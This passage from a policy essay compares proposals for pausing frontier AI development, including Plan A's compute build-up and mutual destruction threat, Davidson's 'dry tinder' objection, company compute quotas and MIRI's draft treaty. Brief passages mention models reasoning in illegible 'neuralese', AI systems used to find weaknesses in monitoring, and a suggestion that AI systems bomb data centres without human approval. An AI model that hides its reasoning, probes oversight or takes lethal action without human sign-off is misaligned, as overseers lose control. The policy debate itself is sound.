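Useful safety research during the pause changes the comparison a great deal. Suppose the developer moves its capability-research compute into safety research for a year, and this research is as productive as in Gan's main scenario. The probability of catastrophe falls to 15 per cent if the developer then replays the original path at its normal pace, and to about 20 per cent if it rushes, although the pause starts six weeks later in the rushed case. Rushing leaves more risk mainly because safety researchers have fewer months before the most capable models arrive, but the risk is still far lower than with no pause.

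Bostrom prefers a later pause. Under many of the assumptions he tests, it is best to move quickly to general AI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. AI Impacts likewise thinks time is more valuable close to dangerous capability levels, when researchers have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with. Gan finds that an early pause is best in his main scenario, but the best starting date moves to month 9.2 if safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end.

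A late pause leaves less room for error because a dangerous model stays in use during the pause. Waiting another month lowers the total risk until month 16.7 if the freed compute goes to safety, but only until month 14.8 if all the compute goes to customers. Both figures apply if safety research is as productive as in Gan's main scenario and the developer returns to its old path after the pause.

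## Rules that limit the build-up

Gan's model fixes the growth of compute in advance, but governments that agree on a limit could also decide how much compute builds up under it. They could restrict more inputs, make it less rewarding to invest in the unrestricted ones, or ensure that the stock disappears or comes into use slowly when the limit ends. These approaches target the second, third and fourth premises of the backfire argument. The most detailed proposal of 2026 would instead build up compute on purpose and rely on a threat to destroy it.

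### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, released Plan A in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the group's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the plan.

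The plan depends on a deal between the United States and China. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would help inspectors find the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of them. The chips they found would then go to data centres that auditors from both countries could visit.

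Under the plan in *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)*, governments would first stop all new training runs, then allow them again after long negotiations. From the early 2030s, companies would train stronger models under a capability ceiling that both countries raised together. They would stop training again in the mid-2030s, when AI had reached about the level of top human experts, and spend years using those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

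Under the plan, most progress would come from extra compute instead of better algorithms, partly because chips are easier to guard than ideas. A very large model can also reason in readable text, whereas a smaller model with cleverer methods may reason in "neuralese", strings of internal numbers that people can't follow. The world's compute would therefore grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year after that. This is close to deliberate displacement, because the plan holds back algorithms and directs developers' effort into compute.

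### The dry tinder objection

Tom Davidson sets out the main objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The plan is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in capability as AI systems take over the research that improves them. But if the deal broke down, the accumulated compute would make such an explosion much faster. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much compute makes it about five times as fast. The table also includes the rule from Gan's model, in which speed grows more slowly, with the square root of compute.

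| | Deal collapses in 2033 | Deal collapses in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute compared with 2030 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| Speed-up on the AI Futures Project's estimate | 25 times | about 600 times |
| Time for an explosion that would have taken a year | 2 weeks | about 14 hours |
| Speed-up on the square-root rule | 10 times | 100 times |
| Time for an explosion that would have taken a year | 5 weeks | under 4 days |

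Even the slower times are probably too short, because not every step in research speeds up with more chips. If a team has to wait a week to see whether a change worked, extra chips let it test more changes in that week but don't shorten the wait. The estimate also comes from a model that nobody has tested at anything like 10,000 times today's compute. Still, Davidson's objection would hold even if the explosion took a few weeks rather than hours, because governments would have little time to respond.

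Unused algorithms would also accumulate. Companies could still look for new methods but would have to publish them, and a consortium of governments would decide which ones were too dangerous to use. Davidson thinks a developer that broke the rules could apply all the forbidden methods almost at once. That is more plausible for methods that work equally well at any size than for those that help only in large runs.

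More projects would also be able to race as more companies and countries acquired enough compute and software. Each would have reason to fear that another had started in secret, and so reason to start first. The build-up therefore makes a collapse more likely as well as more dangerous.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to end in extinction, making it a hundred times faster can hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, a failed deal could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

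Whether a deal is worth signing depends heavily on the risks assumed, as two invented examples show. In the first, the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent with no deal, 15 per cent with a deal that holds and 90 per cent with one that collapses. Signing lowers the total risk as long as the chance of collapse is below 80 per cent. In the second, the three risks are 10, 5 and 40 per cent, and the chance of collapse has to be below about 14 per cent. One of Plan A's supplements puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years at about 50 per cent. That estimate would justify the deal in the first example and rule it out in the second.

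Davidson thinks the basic logic of Plan A is sound and that the benefits of growing compute might well outweigh the drawbacks. He doesn't conclude that governments should let AI development run at full speed. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls Davidson's criticism constructive. Carlsmith and the philosopher Toby Ord also regard build-up as a real drawback of restraint but not a decisive argument against it. The dispute is mostly about which inputs a limit should cover.

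### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project knew about the problem before it published the plan. Its remedy, "mutually assured compute destruction", targets the fourth premise by trying to ensure that the stock doesn't outlast the deal. The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If one country caught the other breaking the deal, it would stop the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

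Each country would keep a smaller reserve in "cold storage", out of the other's reach and in proportion to what it owned before the deal. If the agreement collapsed, both countries would return to roughly where they started, at least in hardware. They would keep the algorithms and chip designs that the world had developed in the meantime.

Davidson has three doubts about this. If an explosion takes only days, inspectors who need several days to confirm a violation will be too late. Even if they are quicker, the offender could copy its best models and methods to another site before it loses the data centres. It could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, so Davidson proposes that AI systems everywhere refuse such work.

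He also doubts that a country could destroy the data centres in time, because the offender might have secretly disabled the chips' shutdown mechanism or flown in troops to defend the sites. Keeping each country's armed forces away from its own data centres would help. A third power makes the arrangement harder to design. For example, if Europe caught up and placed some data centres near China, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

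Davidson's greatest concern is whether governments would carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, the United States doesn't attack Russia because Russia would strike back. By the same reasoning, China wouldn't attack American data centres because it would lose its own. China would also fall further behind. In the plan's figures for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China has 20 per cent, but the United States has 80 per cent of the compute in cold storage and China has 8 per cent. Destroying all the compute outside cold storage would therefore increase the American advantage from less than two to one to ten to one.

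The destruction could extend well beyond data centres. A country that still had its chip factories, and robots able to build more of them, could soon replace what it had lost. Davidson argues that the other side would have to destroy these too, which by then might mean destroying most of the physical economy. Governments would therefore be risking some of their most valuable assets under this plan, whereas in past arms control they tended to give up the equipment they wanted least.

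A critic who writes as 1a3orn raises a different problem in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. Radar can show a nuclear missile launch, but nothing shows as clearly that somebody has started a dangerous AI project. Governments might have to rely on a panel of experts who disagree. They would also know that a rival could use the threat for other purposes. For example, China might gain by destroying everybody's AI chips if its economy depended on them less than America's did.

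1a3orn also objects that the plan has no way to settle disputes short of destruction. In one part of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that can keep learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators don't. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. 1a3orn doubts that either country would put its economy at a rival's mercy on those terms.

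One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. He argued that publishing research and threatening to destroy compute would be better than the present situation, even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the plan is incomplete, but it doesn't make a government any more likely to destroy its own economy's computing power to punish a rival.

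A reader who replied to Forethought expected good enough monitoring of compute to solve most of the problems with the threat. Better monitoring would help detect violations, but a government that knows about one can still hesitate to act. To get around this, Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but both countries could lose their compute to a false alarm before anyone had time to check it.

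The data centres would also need a host country. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres because their country is a soft target for the United States. The article itself says this isn't an especially hard part of the plan if Canada earns enough from it.

### Limiting hardware instead

Davidson leans towards having governments ban new compute and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better algorithms, which is the reverse of Plan A. This approach would keep the most visible part of the stock from building up, so a collapse would be less dangerous and governments could more easily stop again if something went wrong.

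His best argument is that governments could change their policy more easily if they began with limited hardware. If they then found that they couldn't trust models built on new algorithms, they could add chips, though this would take time. If they began with plentiful hardware and found that they couldn't monitor or destroy it reliably, they would have to scrap data centres and factories that many people depended on, which may be politically impossible.

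The drawback of a hardware ban is that it leaves algorithms unrestricted, and they are harder to control than hardware. Better algorithms can leak to secret projects, and the reader who defended monitoring also worries that somebody could discover a far more efficient kind of AI without warning. Davidson suggests favouring algorithms that work only with large amounts of compute, and designing software to run badly on the chips a secret project is likely to have. Neither measure would stop legitimate developers from accumulating methods. On the estimates given earlier, algorithmic progress alone could sustain about half the previous growth in effective compute.

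The amount of legal compute also affects how much a secret project matters. If 1.5 per cent of the chips that existed in 2030 stayed hidden, and the legal stock then grew a hundredfold, the hidden chips would make up about 0.015 per cent of the total. A hardware ban would keep their share at 1.5 per cent, which could give their owner a more useful advantage. But a larger legal stock is harder to guard, because a cheat who diverted 0.015 per cent of it would gain as much compute as the original hidden stock. So it is unclear whether growth in legal compute makes secret projects more or less dangerous overall.

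In a discussion of the plan with the AI Futures Project, a contributor from Lightcone, which worked on the scenario, also preferred heavy restrictions on the supply of compute. He guessed that in many cases they would gain 15 to 30 years without much effort to stop algorithmic progress. That is possible if researchers need a lot of compute for experiments to discover new methods, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, but much less likely if they can do most of the work on modest hardware.

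### What other rules leave free

Other proposals combine limits differently. The broadest is a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and where Soares works. The table compares it with two quotas from the AI Futures Project and several rules that governments could add to almost any limit.

| Rule | What it limits | What can still build up | How inspectors would check | Main cost |
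|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Algorithms in use and the level of capability | Chips, and methods nobody may use | Audits of declared data centres | A faster race if the deal collapses |
| Ban on new hardware | Chips and chip factories | Algorithms | Visits to factories and data centres | Less compute for every purpose, and models that are harder to understand |
| 100 per cent of compute for customers | Training and research | Chips, training data and cheaper ways to run models | Auditors inside companies | No new models or large safety experiments |
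| 70 per cent for customers, 25 per cent for safety | The share of compute for capability research | Chips, and research compute along with them | Auditors, and publication of safety work | Slower research, with most of the delay at low capability levels |
| MIRI's agreement | Large training runs, chips and dangerous research | Knowledge, and any secret work | Tracking of chips and monitoring of research | Lost benefits and intrusive enforcement |
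| Compulsory publication | The private profit from new methods | A public stock of methods | Comparison of published work with company records | Help for secret projects |
| Falling thresholds | The size of runs, as methods improve | Chips and untested methods | Checks on ever smaller data centres | Restrictions on more and more ordinary users |
| Gradual lifting | How fast developers may use the stock | Whatever the limit allowed | The same checks, for longer | Extra years of restriction |

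### Quotas on how companies use compute

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes rules that the American government could adopt without waiting for China. The group wrote it shortly after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for government help in pacing the frontier. The group calls its proposals tentative.

The simplest rule would let companies use their compute only to serve outside customers, so any chips those customers didn't need would have to sit idle. This would stop frontier training almost immediately while letting companies earn money from their existing models. But they would have no reason to stop buying chips as long as demand for those models kept growing.

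The AI Futures Project admits two other gaps. Companies could prepare training data for use after the pause, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. If engineers halved the compute needed for each answer, a company could serve twice as many customers with the same chips. Once the rule ended, it could instead serve the same customers with half its chips and use the rest for training.

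The group would limit the build-up of data by having companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on records of customers' use. Otherwise, an outside firm could use a company's models to produce training material and sell it back. The agreement would also have to outlast the pause, or the company could start its next training run with several years of stored conversations.

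Companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for outside customers and, under a second quota, 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for improving capability. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would advance capability as much as using another 5 per cent of compute to improve capability directly. On that assumption, the two quotas together would slow progress about as much as a single rule reserving 90 per cent for customers.

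Regulators would struggle to decide which research counts as safety research, because much of it improves both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results of any research they count as safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety quota to improve capability would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The group would start with a safety quota of only 5 per cent and raise it if the published work proved useful.

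A percentage quota weakens as a company buys more chips. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses half for research, as OpenAI did in 2025. A 5 per cent quota would cut its capability research from 50 units to 5. If its fleet quadruples every year, 5 per cent of the fleet will equal 50 units after about 20 months. The company would still be doing only a tenth of the research it would have done without the quota, but regulators could no longer count on the original level of restraint.

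The quota may even encourage displacement. To get one more unit for capability research, the company has to buy 20, of which 14 go to customers and 5 to safety research. If customers pay enough to cover the cost of their 14, the extra cost is mainly the 5 units for safety. A profitable company in a close race might think that worthwhile, but one with few customers would probably cut its research instead.

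The AI Futures Project wants governments to measure capability regularly and adjust the quotas. In the example, keeping capability research at 5 units while the fleet quadruples would require cutting research's share of the fleet from 5 per cent to 1.25 per cent. A quota set as a fixed number of units would achieve this more simply, but it could also stop a small company from growing while letting a large one stay ahead.

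Another of the group's options would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. A company could keep developing stronger models and sell them to the public before using them for research. When the rule ended, the company could use its newest model for research the same day, so the activation time would be close to zero. But the backlog would be limited, because the newest model could be at most nine months ahead of the one already in use.

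The group would prefer a rule that caps the risk each company creates, if regulators could make it work. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate that risk. In one example, the limit averages 1 per cent a month for each of three companies over 18 months, which compounds to a combined risk of about 42 per cent. That is a very high risk for a government to permit, but in the same example the risk at full speed is 75 per cent. Assessors could in principle count unused chips and methods against a company, but the group accepts that short-term assessments may miss dangers a company leaves for later or passes on to others.

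Auditors and whistleblowers might be enough to enforce these rules within one country. Rival governments would want stronger checks, such as devices that monitor a data centre's network or equipment that allows chips to run models but not train them. Some of this technology is not ready, and the think tank IFP recommends that government and industry jointly build a fully verifiable data centre to develop it.

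Build-up is a smaller problem for a purely American limit because the limit probably couldn't last long. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, and the United States could then speed up again. The group therefore considers compute destruction less important for such a limit. At recent growth rates, the world's AI compute could still triple in that year.

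### MIRI's agreement

MIRI's draft agreement leaves fewer inputs unrestricted than any of these quotas do. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and check how their owners use them. It would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The limits would stay until the world could develop superintelligence safely.

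This challenges the second premise most directly, because developers couldn't respond to a limit on training by openly shifting to work on algorithms. Some latent capacity would remain. The stock of chips would shrink only if governments restricted production or destroyed chips as well as tracking them. Researchers would remember what they already knew, and a few might keep working in secret.

The limits on research are the hardest part to enforce, since they require governments to monitor what people study as well as what they build. MIRI accepts that its agreement could increase the risk of authoritarian rule, but thinks the present course increases it more. The agreement would also give up the American lead in AI, expose sensitive information to inspectors, hurt industry and financial markets, and deny people the benefits of more capable AI. MIRI considers these drawbacks better than a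 race to superintelligence.

Supporters of Plan A mostly object that such a halt would not last. Alexander points out that the Iran deal barely lasted two years and that START and New START held for a few decades before they ended. He thinks an agreement that achieved nothing for fifty years would probably fall apart, so governments should aim to get what they want from it within a decade or two. He adds that chips and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, until somebody could train a dangerous model on the kind of hardware a university owns. Stopping that too might require authoritarian measures or slower economic growth.

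Iran and New START are only two cases, and the expiry of New START did not obviously lead either side to load its stored warheads. But a long halt must survive many changes of government. If it fails after 20 years, the outcome will depend on how well it has restrained chips and algorithms in that time. MIRI's agreement has an advantage over Plan A here, because it is meant to leave behind fewer chips and less algorithmic progress.

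Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written. He calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but expects people working with AI systems on safety to convince themselves of wrong answers and proceed. He sees some chance that the attempt would produce evidence alarming enough to persuade governments to shut development down. By then, governments would have far more compute to deal with than if they had begun with MIRI's agreement.

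### Making companies publish their research

Compulsory publication would weaken the third premise, because a company gains little by paying to discover a method that competitors can copy at once. Plan A calls this policy "total research transparency". The policy would also let outside researchers spot dangerous practices and check whether companies were following the rules.

But publication makes the same methods available to everyone. In the discussion with the AI Futures Project, one critic argued that AI had advanced mainly because researchers shared their ideas freely. His example was Google's publication of the Transformer, on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their models. He wanted governments to let only researchers with a security clearance see advanced work and to punish anyone who spread it.

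One of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another participant pointed out that the restrictions might not protect the deal either. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would know about any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret.

Publication could therefore reduce spending on algorithms and still enlarge the stock of algorithms each developer can use. Which effect is larger probably depends on why people do the research. A company seeking an advantage over its rivals has good reason to stop doing it, but academics and companies that mainly want better products may not. If the limit applied only in the United States, the AI Futures Project would require publication only of safety research, because Chinese developers could use anything else that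 American companies published.

### Lowering the limit, then lifting it slowly

A fixed cap on training runs weakens as methods improve. Regulators could lower it every year to compensate. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a cap that began at 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 after five years. If they became six times as efficient each year, it would have to fall to about 10^22.

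Lowering the compute cap over time would stop developers from using better algorithms to get round it, but it wouldn't stop them from accumulating chips. The gap between the compute they owned and the compute they could use in one run would grow faster than under a fixed cap. Inspectors would also have to watch smaller and smaller data centres, and eventually many users with no interest in frontier AI. A published timetable would encourage developers to complete their largest runs just before each reduction, so regulators might do better to announce only the method for calculating the next cap.

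Gradual lifting applies when the limit ends. Suppose the largest possible training run grows threefold a year because developers keep adding chips, and a two-year pause holds actual runs at their old size. After the pause, developers could train a model with nine times as much compute as before. If regulators then let the cap rise threefold a year, the largest actual run would grow at its normal pace, and the ninefold gap between actual and possible runs would never close. If they let the cap rise sixfold a year, the gap would halve each year and close after a little over three years.

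Each step would give developers and safety researchers a chance to study a somewhat stronger model before the next. Regulators could also stop the increases if something went wrong. Plan A's shared ceiling works similarly, since the United States and China raise it together. But inspections would have to continue for several more years, when many people will think the emergency has passed, and companies with idle chips will press for faster increases.

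A timetable binds only the countries that stay in the agreement. If the agreement collapses suddenly, the size of the jump will depend on how much latent capacity the earlier rules allowed countries to build up.
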